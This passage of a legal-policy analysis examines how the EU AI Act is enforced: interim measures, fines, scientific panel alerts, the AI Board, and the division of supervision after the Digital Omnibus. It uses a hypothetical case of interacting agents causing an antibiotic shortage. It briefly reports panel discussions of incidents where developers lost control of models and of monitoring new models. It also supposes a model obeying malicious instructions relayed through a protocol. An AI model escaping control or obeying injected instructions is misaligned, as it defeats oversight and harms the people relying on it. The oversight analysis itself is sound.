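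CCIA Europe argued that the Commission had no authority to create this power. It said that the AI Act and the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation provide for interim measures only against AI systems, and that an implementing act cannot go beyond the law it implements. It asked the Commission to delete the provision, but the Commission kept it with essentially the same wording.

The regulation's text partly supports the objection. It cites Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act as its specific legal bases. Article 92(6) authorises rules on how to conduct evaluations, and Article 101(6) authorises "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may end in a fine. An order to keep a model off the market is not part of an evaluation, is hard to call a safeguard for the provider, and comes before the proceedings begin. None of the regulation's recitals explains where the power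 to make such an order comes from.

The best defence is that Article 93 of the Act already contains this power. It lets the Commission restrict or withdraw a model without first opening proceedings, and one recital of the regulation confirms that the Commission can request measures before that stage. On this reading, Article 5(3) only describes how to use Article 93 in an emergency. The order would then also be enforceable as an Article 93 measure, since Article 101 provides for fines when a provider ignores such a measure but does not mention interim measures. However, the regulation does not cite Article 93 as its basis, and Article 93 does not authorise the Commission to adopt implementing acts.

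Uuk defended interim measures on different grounds, arguing that faults in a model can spread quickly to the companies and people who use it and that the precautionary principle in EU law supports fast action. His arguments are good reasons for the Commission to have the power, but they don't show that it could create the power by implementing act. He also wanted the text to let the Commission order interim measures after proceedings had opened as well as before, and to confirm that the measures cover models already on sale, but the final regulation makes neither change.

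If Article 5(3) creates a new power, CCIA Europe has the stronger legal case. An urgent order would be easier to defend if the Commission also based it on Article 93. A provider could challenge the order in the EU courts, which would have to choose between these readings.

CCIA Europe also complained that Article 5(3) gives providers no right to be heard. Article 94 of the Act partly addresses this by giving model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, which CCIA Europe cites as the source of the right to be heard. An implementing act cannot take away these rights, which the recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* describes as a safeguard where the Act's own procedures are not enough.

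CCIA Europe warned that interim measures could disrupt many products built on a model and might be unworkable for open-source models. The Commission can order a developer to stop distributing its model's weights, but the order would not affect copies that others have already downloaded.

### The provider's defence

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and let it respond. The provider has at least 21 days to do so, up from 14 in the draft. CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases. The Commission can extend the deadline if the provider gives good reasons before it expires. The written response cannot exceed 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence.

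Once the provider has the preliminary findings, it can request access to the Commission's file to prepare its defence. It receives every document the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Because the rest of the file may include competitors' secrets, the Commission normally shows the full, unredacted file only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts hired by the provider. These advisers cannot pass on what they read.

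If one of these advisers takes a job with the provider or a competitor during the investigation or within three years after it, both the adviser and the provider must tell the Commission. The adviser must also give an assurance that they no longer have access to the documents. The provider's engineers may never see some of the evidence against their model, so the provider must rely on outsiders to judge the technical value of that evidence. The file also excludes the internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board and the scientific panel, although the Commission can disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement.

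If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings by a decision. It can reopen them if, for example, the provider gave misleading information or the model's systemic risks have changed significantly.

### How large can a fine be?

The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives a single ceiling: 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage takes over once turnover passes €500 million. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and that it did at least one of four things:

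- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failed to answer a request for information, or answered it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly;
- failed to comply with a measure under Article 93;
- failed to give access to a model for an evaluation.

Christoph mistakenly gives a lower ceiling, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for refusing information or access. The marked-up Act in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that these figures come from Article 99(5), which covers misleading information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify AI products. Christoph estimates that 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, so the lower ceiling would cut its maximum fine for withholding documents by more than €6 billion. It would also give providers an incentive to obstruct an investigation that might uncover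 something worse.

Small companies get less protection under Article 101 than under Article 99. Article 99 caps their fines at the lower of a percentage of turnover and a fixed amount, but Article 101 has no such rule. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million that provides a general-purpose model therefore faces a maximum fine of €15 million, not €600,000 (3% of its turnover). The Commission must still keep the fine proportionate and consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted and what commitments the provider has made, including those in the Code of Practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

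Article 101 also refers to periodic penalty payments, which build up until a company complies. As Uuk noted, it does not specify when the Commission can impose them or how high they can go. He asked the Commission to fill the gap, but the final regulation only repeats the term in its rules on time limits. The Commission can fine a model provider for a delay, but it has no clear power to charge the provider for each further day.

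The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the infringement or, if it was continuous, from the day it ended. Any step in the investigation restarts the period, up to a total of ten years. Suppose a provider stopped breaking the rules on 1 September 2026 and the Commission sent it an information request on 1 September 2028. The new deadline would be September 2033, and further steps could extend it as far as September 2036. Court proceedings over the Commission's decision suspend the period. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it.

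### What did industry get?

BSA (2026), an association of business software companies, also called for proportionality and legal certainty. CCIA Europe's response was detailed enough to compare with the final text point by point.

| Issue | March 2026 draft | CCIA Europe's request | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Up to everything employees can access | APIs first, deeper access as a last resort | Must suit the evaluation's objectives, but can exceed employees' access |
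| Logging | Disable and remove | Delete the power | Disable |
| Objections to experts | No formal procedure | A formal right to object | Providers can submit reasoned objections |
| Real-time data sharing | Commission decides the method | Consult the provider or delete the power | Commission may invite the provider's proposals |
| Interim measures | Allowed before proceedings | Delete the power, or at least add a right to be heard | No substantial change |
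| Reply to preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least four weeks | At least 21 days |
| Reopening closed cases | "At any time" | Only for significant new evidence | Phrase removed, but the list of grounds is still open |
| Time limit for fines | Each investigative step restarts it | Pause it instead | No change |

Industry gained more time and better opportunities to comment, but the Commission gave up none of its main powers. The concession on access may matter most, because a provider can now argue that a demand goes beyond what the evaluation needs.

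### What if the problem lies with someone else?

All of these powers apply to providers of general-purpose models. The Commission can ask them for information, test their models, request measures and fine them. In the hospital case, it could investigate lab A, lab B and the developer of the carrier's model, as long as each investigation concerned that company's own duties or the systemic risks of its own model.

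The company behind the pricing tool does not make a model, so the AI Office could not use these powers to demand its records, inspect its server or order it to change how it sets prices. The AI Office could ask lab A for any information it held about the tool that was relevant to lab A's compliance. But the start-up chose the tool, so lab A may never have heard of it.

The hospital, a deployer, is also outside these powers. It cannot use the complaints channel for downstream providers, because it did not build the agent. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* accepts complaints from anyone about certain AI systems, but excludes infringements of Articles 53 to 55. The hospital could complain to a national market surveillance authority, which could then ask the Commission to act. The Future of Life Institute thinks such a complaint might cover a breach by a model provider, but acknowledges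 that nobody has confirmed this reading.

The start-up that built the purchasing agent can complain about lab A, but it would have to allege that lab A broke its duties, and lab A may have met all of them. The AI Office has separate powers over some AI systems. Those powers might cover an agent whose model and system come from the same company, but they would not cover the start-up merely because it uses lab A's model.

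The remedies also suit this case poorly. If the Commission had lab A's model withdrawn, the hospital's agent would stop cancelling orders, but every other product that relies on the model would shut down too, including those that work well. The wholesaler's and carrier's agents would keep responding to the pricing tool. A short pause in the tool's price updates might break the cycle with far less disruption, but the Commission cannot order one under these articles.

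## How does an alert from the scientific panel work?

The AI Office can use its powers only after someone notices a problem. Article 68 of the Act creates a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the office, and Article 90 lets the panel send the office a qualified alert about a general-purpose model.

The Commission originally wanted these alerts to cover the year between August 2025, when model providers' duties began, and August 2026, when it could start enforcing them. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that it planned to rely on the panel during that time. But applications to join stayed open until 14 September 2025, and the Commission did not appoint the members until 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), which left only two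 months before enforcement could start.

### Who sits on the panel?

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows the panel up to 60 members, and the Commission appointed all 60. They serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. Each EU country, as well as Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, should have between one and three nationals on the panel if enough suitable people apply. Nationals of these 30 countries must make up at least four-fifths of the members. The Commission's list shows 49 members from these countries, one more than the minimum, and 11 from elsewhere, including Canada, China and the United States.

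Members must declare their interests publicly. They cannot work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. This ban covers only the term of office, so former employees of AI companies can join, such as Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI until 2024. Their inside knowledge of how a lab works is useful because the panel will rarely see a lab's documents. The regulation leaves open whether the ban covers a contract between a provider and a member's employer, such as a research organisation that tests models for a fee.

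The panel recommends a chair and vice-chair from its members, and the Commission appoints them. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. For each task, the Commission can appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. It must consult the chair first.

The panel has no staff of its own. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, provide its secretariat. The panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt rules of procedure, so the AI Office, which receives the panel's warnings, has a say in how the panel works.

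Most members are academics. The Commission lists their fields as capability testing, risk assessment, technical safeguards, misuse, cyberattacks, providers' own security, "emergent systemic risks" and the measurement of computing power. Several members have worked on multi-agent risk, though the Commission doesn't list it as a separate field. Sahar Abdelnabi and Mario Fritz co-wrote a study of negotiations between language-model agents, some of which were greedy or tried to sabotage a deal. Zhijing Jin co-wrote an experiment in which agents shared a limited resource, such as a fishery, and usually exhausted it. Karl Tuyls has long studied game theory and how learning agents adapt to one another.

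### From a suspicion to a vote

Suppose a panel member reads test results in which purchasing agents built on lab A's model cancel large numbers of orders after small price changes. The member can start preparing an alert without waiting for a request from the AI Office. But the work would be unpaid, because the regulation provides fees only for tasks the AI Office requested.

The European Commission's *Article 90* page gives two grounds for an alert. The panel must have reason to suspect one of the following:

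- A general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level".
- A general-purpose model meets the conditions in Article 51 for classification as a model with systemic risk.

The second ground would suit a model that is below the computation threshold but as capable as the strongest models, or one whose provider has failed to notify the Commission. Both grounds set a low standard of proof, because the panel does not need evidence of harm or a breach of the Act. But a general worry about where the technology is heading would probably not count as "concrete" and "identifiable".

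The alert must name a point of contact at the model's provider, describe the relevant facts and give the panel's reasons. The panel can add anything else it considers relevant, including information it has gathered itself.

A simple majority of the members must then vote for the alert. With 60 members, that means 31 votes, however many people take part. The panel's rules of procedure can add more specific steps for alerts. They can also allow a silence procedure, in which members who don't object count as agreeing. If the panel used this procedure for alerts, members who were too busy to vote would be much less likely to block one.

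### What can the panel find out?

The panel can ask the Commission to demand information from a company, but cannot demand it directly. The request must go through a rapporteur supported by at least a third of the members (20 people). A member who starts an alert alone would first need to be appointed rapporteur, and the regulation does not oblige the Commission to make that appointment.

The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking account of the provider's trade secrets. If it refuses, it must give the panel its reasons. It also reports regularly to the AI Board on the requests it receives and its decisions.

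If the AI Office agrees, it can prepare a formal request for the Commission to send to the provider. Before the rapporteur sees the reply, they must promise to use it only for the stated purpose and explain how they will keep it confidential. The AI Office can still withhold the documents if it foresees a security or confidentiality risk.

Only the rapporteur and the two contributors get access to the documents. Even if all three support an alert, at least 28 other members must vote for it without having seen the provider's evidence. The regulation doesn't specify how much the three may tell their colleagues. This could be a serious problem for an alert that depends on confidential test results, because a careful scientist may not want to accuse a company on someone else's word.

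Otherwise, the panel must rely on published research, companies' own reports, its members' work and whatever the AI Office chooses to share. It can also hold hearings, though nobody has to attend. If at least three members want a hearing, the chair may ask the secretariat to organise it, and the Commission must publish who took part and what they concluded. A hearing may be the panel's best source on interactions between agents, because the hospital, the wholesaler and the maker of the pricing tool could all describe what happened. The formal information request can only go to providers of general-purpose models.

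### The AI Office's two weeks

The panel sends its alert through a secure interface, where it can also correct or withdraw it. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or ask the provider for corrective measures.

The two weeks start on the day the alert is complete. If the panel sends an alert on 1 March and the AI Office asks a question on 12 March that the panel answers on 2 April, the deadline moves to 16 April. The regulation sets no limit on the number of questions.

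The AI Office must inform the AI Board before it takes any of these measures. The secretariat then appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise the Commission. If the alert was about classification, the Commission may designate the model as one with systemic risk, which makes its provider subject to the stricter duties in Article 55.

If the Commission appoints a panel member to evaluate the model, and that work could affect the member's impartiality in a current panel task, the Commission must give that task to someone else. CCIA Europe worries about members who vote for an alert about a model and then test it, but the regulation has no equivalent rule for this case.

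The AI Office may also decide to take no measures, in which case it closes the alert. Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers, although Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163* describes alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". The regulation does not require the AI Office to tell the AI Board or to give reasons for closing an alert, though it must give reasons when it refuses the panel information. The AI Office could therefore close an alert backed by 31 or more scientists without anyone outside the Office and the panel hearing of it.

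The AI Office can start an investigation without an alert, but an alert adds a deadline and an independent technical judgment that the office would find awkward to ignore, particularly if the alert later became public.

### The panel's first six months

There is no public sign that the panel has issued an alert or an opinion, or adopted rules of procedure. The European Commission's page on the panel, updated on 5 November 2026, mentions none of them. Neither does the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which covers the 23 November meeting.

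The secretariat must publish the panel's rules of procedure "without undue delay", so the lack of published rules probably means the panel has not adopted any. The secretariat must also publish the panel's opinions, except where they would reveal business secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests. The regulation does not list alerts among the documents to be published, so the panel could have issued one confidentially.

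The panel has still influenced enforcement. On 9 October it held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. It also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, and whether people can still monitor new models reliably. The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. None of this required an alert, and informal advice like this may become the panel's usual way of working when the AI Office is already concerned about a problem.

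At the November meeting, the panel began to plan work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and socio-technical risks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and loss of control. These areas largely follow the four risks that the Code of Practice requires every signatory to consider. Interaction between agents has no work area of its own, although the AI Office has invited members to propose topics. Breakout groups of the Advisory Forum, a separate body with members from industry, academia and civil society, did discuss AI agents on 16 November as one possible area for advice (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

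### How the European Systemic Risk Board follows up its warnings

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risk across the EU's financial system, can issue warnings and recommendations under its founding law, Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010. Only recommendations carry a duty to "act or explain", although people often describe warnings that way too. An authority that receives a recommendation must report what it has done or justify doing nothing. If the ESRB finds the justification inadequate, it informs the Council of the EU, among others. The ESRB can also follow a warning with a recommendation.

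| | Scientific panel's alert | ESRB's warning or recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A majority of up to 60 independent experts | A board made up largely of central bank governors, with a two-thirds majority for recommendations |
| Subject | A general-purpose model | Any significant risk to the EU's financial stability |
| Addressee | The AI Office | The EU, its member states, and European or national supervisors |
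| Data | Public material, hearings and, if the AI Office agrees, documents from model providers | Information that supervisors and central banks must supply, normally in aggregate form |
| Publicity | No express duty to publish | The board can publish by a two-thirds majority |
| Follow-up | A decision within two weeks, with no duty to give reasons for closing the alert | For recommendations, a duty to act or justify inaction |

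Luxembourg's housing market shows how the ESRB's two instruments work together. In November 2016 the ESRB published warnings to eight countries about their housing markets. In Luxembourg, it was concerned about high house prices combined with growing household debt. In 2019 it followed up with a recommendation that Luxembourg introduce legally binding limits on mortgage borrowing. Luxembourg passed the necessary law that December, and limits on mortgage size relative to home value took effect in January 2021.

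The ESRB was not solely responsible for this result, because the bill was already before Luxembourg's parliament when the recommendation came. The process took more than four years, which would be far too long for AI agents. But the ESRB could return to the problem, ask for a specific remedy and require an answer. The scientific panel could send a second alert if the first one failed, but the AI Office could close that one without explanation too.

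Who each body can write to matters just as much for the hospital. The ESRB can write to whichever authority has the power to act, including a national government, but the scientific panel cannot send an alert to the regulators of medicines or transport, even if they are the ones who could restart deliveries.

### Could the panel warn about an interaction?

Article 90 refers to "a general-purpose AI model", but the antibiotic shortage came from three agents, each running on a different model, that reacted to the same pricing tool.

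The wording clearly does not cover a protocol on its own. An alert has to identify the provider of a model, and the Model Context Protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages, not a model that can perform a wide range of tasks. The panel could still send an alert about a model and describe the protocol as one of the relevant facts. For example, if lab A's model followed malicious instructions that reached it through the protocol, an alert about the model would make sense because lab A could train it to resist them. But if a flaw in the protocol affected every model equally, an alert about lab A would wrongly attribute the problem to that lab.

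The same reasoning applies to a shared tool, unless the tool contains its own general-purpose model, as some do. The panel could send an alert about that model directly. The pricing tool in the hospital case contains no such model.

A combination of models is the hardest case. The regulation does not prevent the panel from adopting three alerts at once, one for each model, based on the same facts. The first ground in Article 90 also refers to a "risk", not a "systemic risk", so the panel could argue that it need not link the shortage to high-impact capabilities. Since Recital 110 mentions interaction and tool use, a model might "pose" a risk through its foreseeable contact with other agents.

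Against this, Article 90 is titled "Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel", and an alert must name a contact at the provider of a "model with systemic risk". Mishcon de Reya's copy of Article 68 likewise describes the panel's task as warning of "possible systemic risks". It is also hard to argue that lab A's model poses the risk if the hospital's agent would still cancel the orders when running on a different model.

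The narrower reading fits the Act better as a whole. The panel might still be able to send the AI Office an interaction alert, because the regulation has no separate stage at which the office decides whether an alert is admissible. But the office can follow up the alert with an evaluation, or have the risk reduced, only if there is a systemic risk. For a shortage that much simpler models could also have caused, the office would probably close the alert or look for a breach of a provider's ordinary duties.

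The panel would have a stronger case for an alert if thousands of agents ran on one advanced model and all made the same mistake at once. Even if the agents belonged to different companies, the model would have an identifiable provider, and the panel could point to a defect that the provider might be able to fix. The panel would still have to show that the risk reached EU level.

For protocols and tools, the panel's advice may be more useful than its alerts. Under Article 68, the panel's role is to support enforcement for "general-purpose AI models and systems", a phrase repeated in the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The tasks listed in the article are only examples, and members can also start such work on their own initiative. The panel could therefore write an opinion on how agents built on several models behave together, using the pricing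 tool as a case study, and the secretariat would normally have to publish it. The AI Office would have no deadline for responding, but medicines and transport regulators could read the opinion, whereas they might never be able to read an alert.

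## How is supervision divided between the AI Office, the AI Board and national authorities?

Only the AI Office supervises the companies that make general-purpose models. But an agent is also an AI system, and the Act originally left the supervision of most systems to national regulators. In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI moved supervision of some systems to the AI Office. An agent now has one supervisor or two, depending on who made its model and who built the system around it.

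### The AI Board

The AI Board is where the member states work together on applying the Act. Under Article 65, each of the 27 countries sends one representative for a three-year term, which can be renewed once. One of the representatives chairs the meetings. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, attends as an observer, as do Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

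Under the *Rules of Procedure of the European Artificial Intelligence Board* (2024), the Board's members look for consensus first. If they vote, a proposal needs a simple majority of the members (14). The AI Office has no vote, but it has a good deal of influence because it provides the secretariat, drafts the agenda in consultation with the chair, and chairs the sub-groups, although sub-group members can elect a co-chair. If any three countries ask for an agenda item, the AI Office should add it.

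The chair has had little time to build similar influence. The post passed from Hungary to Poland to Denmark at roughly six-month intervals, and the Board had until January 2026 to agree on a longer-term arrangement. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's AI regulatory body set to retain rotating leadership model until mid-2026* that plans for an elected chair had stalled. Cyprus held the chair when the Board met in March 2026.

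Article 65 requires the Board to have two permanent sub-groups. One is for market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that check AI systems. The other is for notifying authorities, which approve the bodies that certify AI products. The Board has set up others, including ones on general-purpose models and technical standards.

Most of the Board's tasks under Article 66 involve advice and coordination. It can make recommendations on how AI value chains are changing and what this means for accountability. It also receives the member states' reports on their experience with systems that integrate general-purpose models. The Board could therefore write an opinion on who should answer for a failure like the hospital's without waiting for the Commission to ask.

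The Board cannot start a case or block one. The AI Office must consult it before evaluating a model and inform it before acting on an alert from the scientific panel, but it can go ahead even if the Board disagrees. The Commission must also involve the Board when it writes guidelines on the Act. The new Articles 75a to 75d do not require the AI Office to consult the Board in cases involving AI systems.

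The European Commission lists four Board meetings for 2025 and four for 2026, the last on 18 November. The minutes of one early meeting, the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025), record that several members wanted more consultation with member states and more time to respond. After a briefing from the AI Office's safety team, members also showed keen interest in working more closely on AI safety. A year later, the European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026) reported discussions on a draft code for labelling AI-generated content, the Omnibus negotiations and national test environments for AI.

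In July 2026 the Board confirmed that the labelling code was adequate, as it had done for the Code of Practice on general-purpose models in August 2025. It has also endorsed several reports on standards and a guide to how the Act fits with medical device law. None of the documents on the Commission's list deals specifically with interactions between agents.

### National authorities and how ready they are

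Article 70 requires each country to have at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority. Several regulators may share the work, but one market surveillance authority must act as the country's single point of contact. For high-risk AI in a regulated product, Article 74 normally assigns supervision to the regulator that already checks that product. Financial supervisors are normally responsible for high-risk systems that banks use in their financial services. Data protection authorities or similarly independent bodies supervise certain systems used in policing, border control and justice.

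When they investigate a high-risk system, these authorities can see all of its documentation and training data. They can demand its source code only if they need it to judge whether the system complies and other tests and documents have proved insufficient.

The member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint their authorities. By March 2026 the Commission's list of contact points had entries for only eight of the 27, according to Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), written for the European Parliament's research service. A missing entry seven months after the deadline is a poor sign, though it doesn't prove that a country had no regulator. Board members had already mentioned a lack of resources and technical experts in March 2025. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a collection of member states' comments, Ireland wanted negotiators to consider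 a German suggestion for more time or a pause before the Commission took legal action against late countries. The Omnibus itself did not extend the deadline, but it cites the delays as one reason for postponing the duties for high-risk systems.

Article 74(11) provides for joint investigations, which come closest to the supervision an agent ecosystem would need. National authorities, with or without the Commission, can jointly investigate a category of high-risk AI systems that presents a serious risk in at least two countries. The AI Office helps coordinate the work, and the scientific panel can support it. The Board can also help if the authorities concerned agree.

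These investigations could cover several companies at once, but only if their systems are high-risk. In a question-and-answer session reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission told member states that no system counts as high-risk until the Act's classification rules apply. Those rules now start in December 2027 at the earliest, so Article 74(11) has no practical effect until then.

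### What the Omnibus moved to the AI Office

The original Article 75 already let the AI Office supervise a system if the same provider had developed both the system and its model. It did not exclude national authorities. The amended article makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for two kinds of system:

- **Systems whose model and system come from the same provider or corporate group.** This is the same-provider rule. It covers Anthropic's Claude Code, for example.
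- **Systems that are, or sit inside, a very large online platform or search engine.** The Commission designates these services under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. It doesn't matter who made the model.

The same-provider rule has four exceptions. It does not cover AI related to products under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, or safety components of critical infrastructure. It also does not cover systems for the administration of justice, or certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. These exceptions do not apply to systems on very large platforms.

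In both cases, the AI Office supervises the provider. It supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group. The resulting division looks like this:

| What needs supervision | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | AI Office |
| Systems whose model comes from the same provider or group | AI Office, with the four exceptions |
| Systems that are or sit inside very large platforms or search engines | AI Office |
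| Systems built on another company's general-purpose model | National authorities |
| Systems built on narrower AI models | National authorities |
| Deployers outside the provider's group | National authorities |
| Systems that EU institutions provide or use | EDPS |

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports. The AI Office's exclusive competence and its new powers have applied since 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

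The Omnibus also changed parts of the Act that have little to do with who supervises agents. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists new bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, relief for smaller companies, and wider permission to use sensitive personal data to detect bias.

### New powers over AI systems

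The AI Office has all the powers of a national market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises. Articles 75a to 75d specify how it can use these powers and add some further ones.

The AI Office can ask a company for information by simple request, which the company may decline, or by a binding decision. It can also inspect companies remotely or on site. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff, and seal rooms or files. If national law requires a court's permission, the judge checks that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but cannot review whether the inspection is necessary. Remote inspections may matter more for American labs, since officials have no right to enter premises outside the EU.

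The AI Office can order a company to give access to its system, explain it, and keep any data and documents needed to assess compliance. This is particularly useful for agents because the log of an agent's tool calls may be the only record of why it acted as it did. Article 75a gives the Office the power to order retention in addition to the ordinary market surveillance powers, so a national authority would have to rely on other law for a similar power.

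As in cases about models, a company can offer binding commitments, and the AI Office must send it preliminary findings before deciding that it has broken the rules. The AI Office can then order the company to comply and impose a fine. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches, the same as for model providers, and €35 million or 7% for prohibited practices. The AI Office can also recover the full cost of its work on a breach from the company, and it must publish its decisions on commitments and breaches.

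If a company does not comply with an investigation, a decision or its own commitments, the AI Office can impose periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. A company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, or €100 million a day, would owe up to €5 million a day. The rule is clumsily worded and refers to "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover". Read literally, it might allow 5% of annual turnover every day, or about €1.8 billion for this company, but the same article requires penalties to be proportionate, which this hardly would be.

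The AI Office therefore has stronger powers over Claude Code than over Claude itself. It can inspect Anthropic's EU premises in a case about Claude Code, but Articles 91 to 93 give it no such right in a case about Claude. The rules on models also set no amount for daily penalties. An inspection concerning Claude Code might still produce evidence for a case about Claude, because the AI Office can use what it finds for any purpose of the AI Act. Anthropic could object if the evidence was unrelated to the inspection's declared subject.

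### How national authorities can ask for help

A national authority that suspects a breach involving a system that the AI Office supervises can ask the AI Office to assess it. The request must go through the country's single point of contact, name the company, and explain the facts and the suspected infringement. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, either saying that it intends to act or explaining why it does not. Article 75a also allows a request on weaker grounds, but sets no deadline for the reply.

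Authorities can also ask the AI Office for help when they cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because they lack information about its model. They must first have made all appropriate efforts to get the information themselves. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. The Omnibus left this procedure unchanged. Like joint investigations, it has no practical use until the first systems legally count as high-risk.

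The AI Office must notify the national authority for a market before restricting or withdrawing a system there. National authorities, in turn, must help with the Office's investigations and can carry out inspections on its behalf.

### The case for centralising, and the objections

According to the recitals of the European Union's amending regulation, one authority should supervise a model and the closely linked system to make enforcement more coherent. A national regulator examining ChatGPT would otherwise need to understand a model that only the AI Office can investigate. The recitals give a similar reason for very large platforms, which the Commission already supervises under the Digital Services Act. But they provide that an authority can use information obtained under the AI Act to enforce the Digital Services Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. This removes much of the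 benefit of having one institution do both kinds of supervision.

Centralising supervision should also save staff. According to the Council of the EU document, the Commission estimated that the AI Office would need 53 additional full-time staff, 15 of them from elsewhere in the Commission. Leaving the same work with the member states would require 117, or just over four per country. These figures are for the original proposal, and the final division of work is somewhat different. The Omnibus calls for adequate resources for the AI Office but leaves the amount to the EU's budget process.

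Critics were most concerned about independence. Article 70 requires national authorities to act independently and without bias, but the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also promotes the European AI industry. When member states raised this in December 2025, the Commission replied that the AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority without being one, and so does not have to meet the same independence requirements. The Commission added that it already enforces competition law without a separate agency.

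The legal point may be correct, but it does not answer the concern, because a company has the same interest in an impartial investigator whether the investigator works in Brussels or Dublin. The comparison with competition law is more persuasive, because the Commission has long enforced competition rules against large companies while pursuing an industrial policy. MediaLaws' *AI Act and Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, and the EDPS wanted stronger guarantees of the AI Office's independence. The final text gives companies procedural rights and access to the courts, but does not make the AI Office independent of the Commission.

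According to Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, the two data protection bodies also warned that exclusivity might leave national authorities unable to act if the AI Office did not. The four-month deadline partly addresses this, since the AI Office must now answer a formal request. But if it refuses, Article 75 gives the national authority no power to take over the case. Regulators that enforce other laws, such as data protection authorities, keep their own powers.

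In a press release, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) also asked legislators to state in the articles themselves that the AI Office's role does not overlap with the EDPS's supervision of EU institutions. The legislators put that clarification in a recital instead, but Article 74(9) still makes the EDPS the market surveillance authority for those institutions.

### Who would supervise the hospital's suppliers?

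In the hospital case, no single authority would supervise all three agents and the pricing tool they share.

| Part of the supply chain | Who supervises the model? | Who supervises the system? |
|---|---|---|
| The start-up's purchasing agent | AI Office, through lab A | A national authority, through the start-up |
| Lab B's sales agent | AI Office, through lab B | AI Office, through lab B |
| The carrier's agent on a modified open model | AI Office, through the original developer or, if the changes are large enough, the company that made them | Normally a national authority, but possibly the AI Office if one company or group provides both the model and the agent |
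| The pricing tool | Nobody, because it contains no general-purpose model | Nobody under the AI Act, because it is not an AI system |

The hospital, wholesaler and carrier are deployers, so national authorities supervise how they use their agents. If the companies are in different countries, several national authorities may be involved. The AI Office could order lab B to keep its agent's logs, but it could not give the start-up the same order, even though the two agents were dealing with each other.

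Suppose the national authority examining the start-up's agent thinks something in lab A's model made the agent cancel so many orders. The authority cannot use the 30-day procedure, because the start-up's agent is not legally high-risk today and may never be. It can ask the AI Office to use its powers over lab A, but Article 88 sets no deadline for a reply. The four-month procedure is available only for lab B's agent, and four months is far too long for a hospital without antibiotics to wait.

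### Why the same-provider rule splits assembled agents

The same-provider rule works best when one company controls the whole product. If lab B's agent behaves badly, the AI Office can examine the model's training, the agent's instructions and the software around it, and order lab B to fix a problem in any of these. For the start-up's agent, a national authority can examine the instructions and the software, while the AI Office examines the model. But the problem may come from how the instructions and the model interact. For example, an instruction not to overpay may be harmless with one model but lead to repeated cancellations with another. Neither authority can fully investigate such a problem without the other.

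Agents that work across company boundaries often combine one company's model, another's software and a third's tools. Under the rule, the AI Office therefore has a complete view of the most integrated products but only a partial view of those built from several companies' parts.

A change of ownership can change who supervises an agent, even when the technology stays the same. If lab A bought the start-up, the two would belong to the same group, and the AI Office would take over supervision of the purchasing agent. The AI Office would also take over if a very large online marketplace integrated the agent, whoever owned the start-up.

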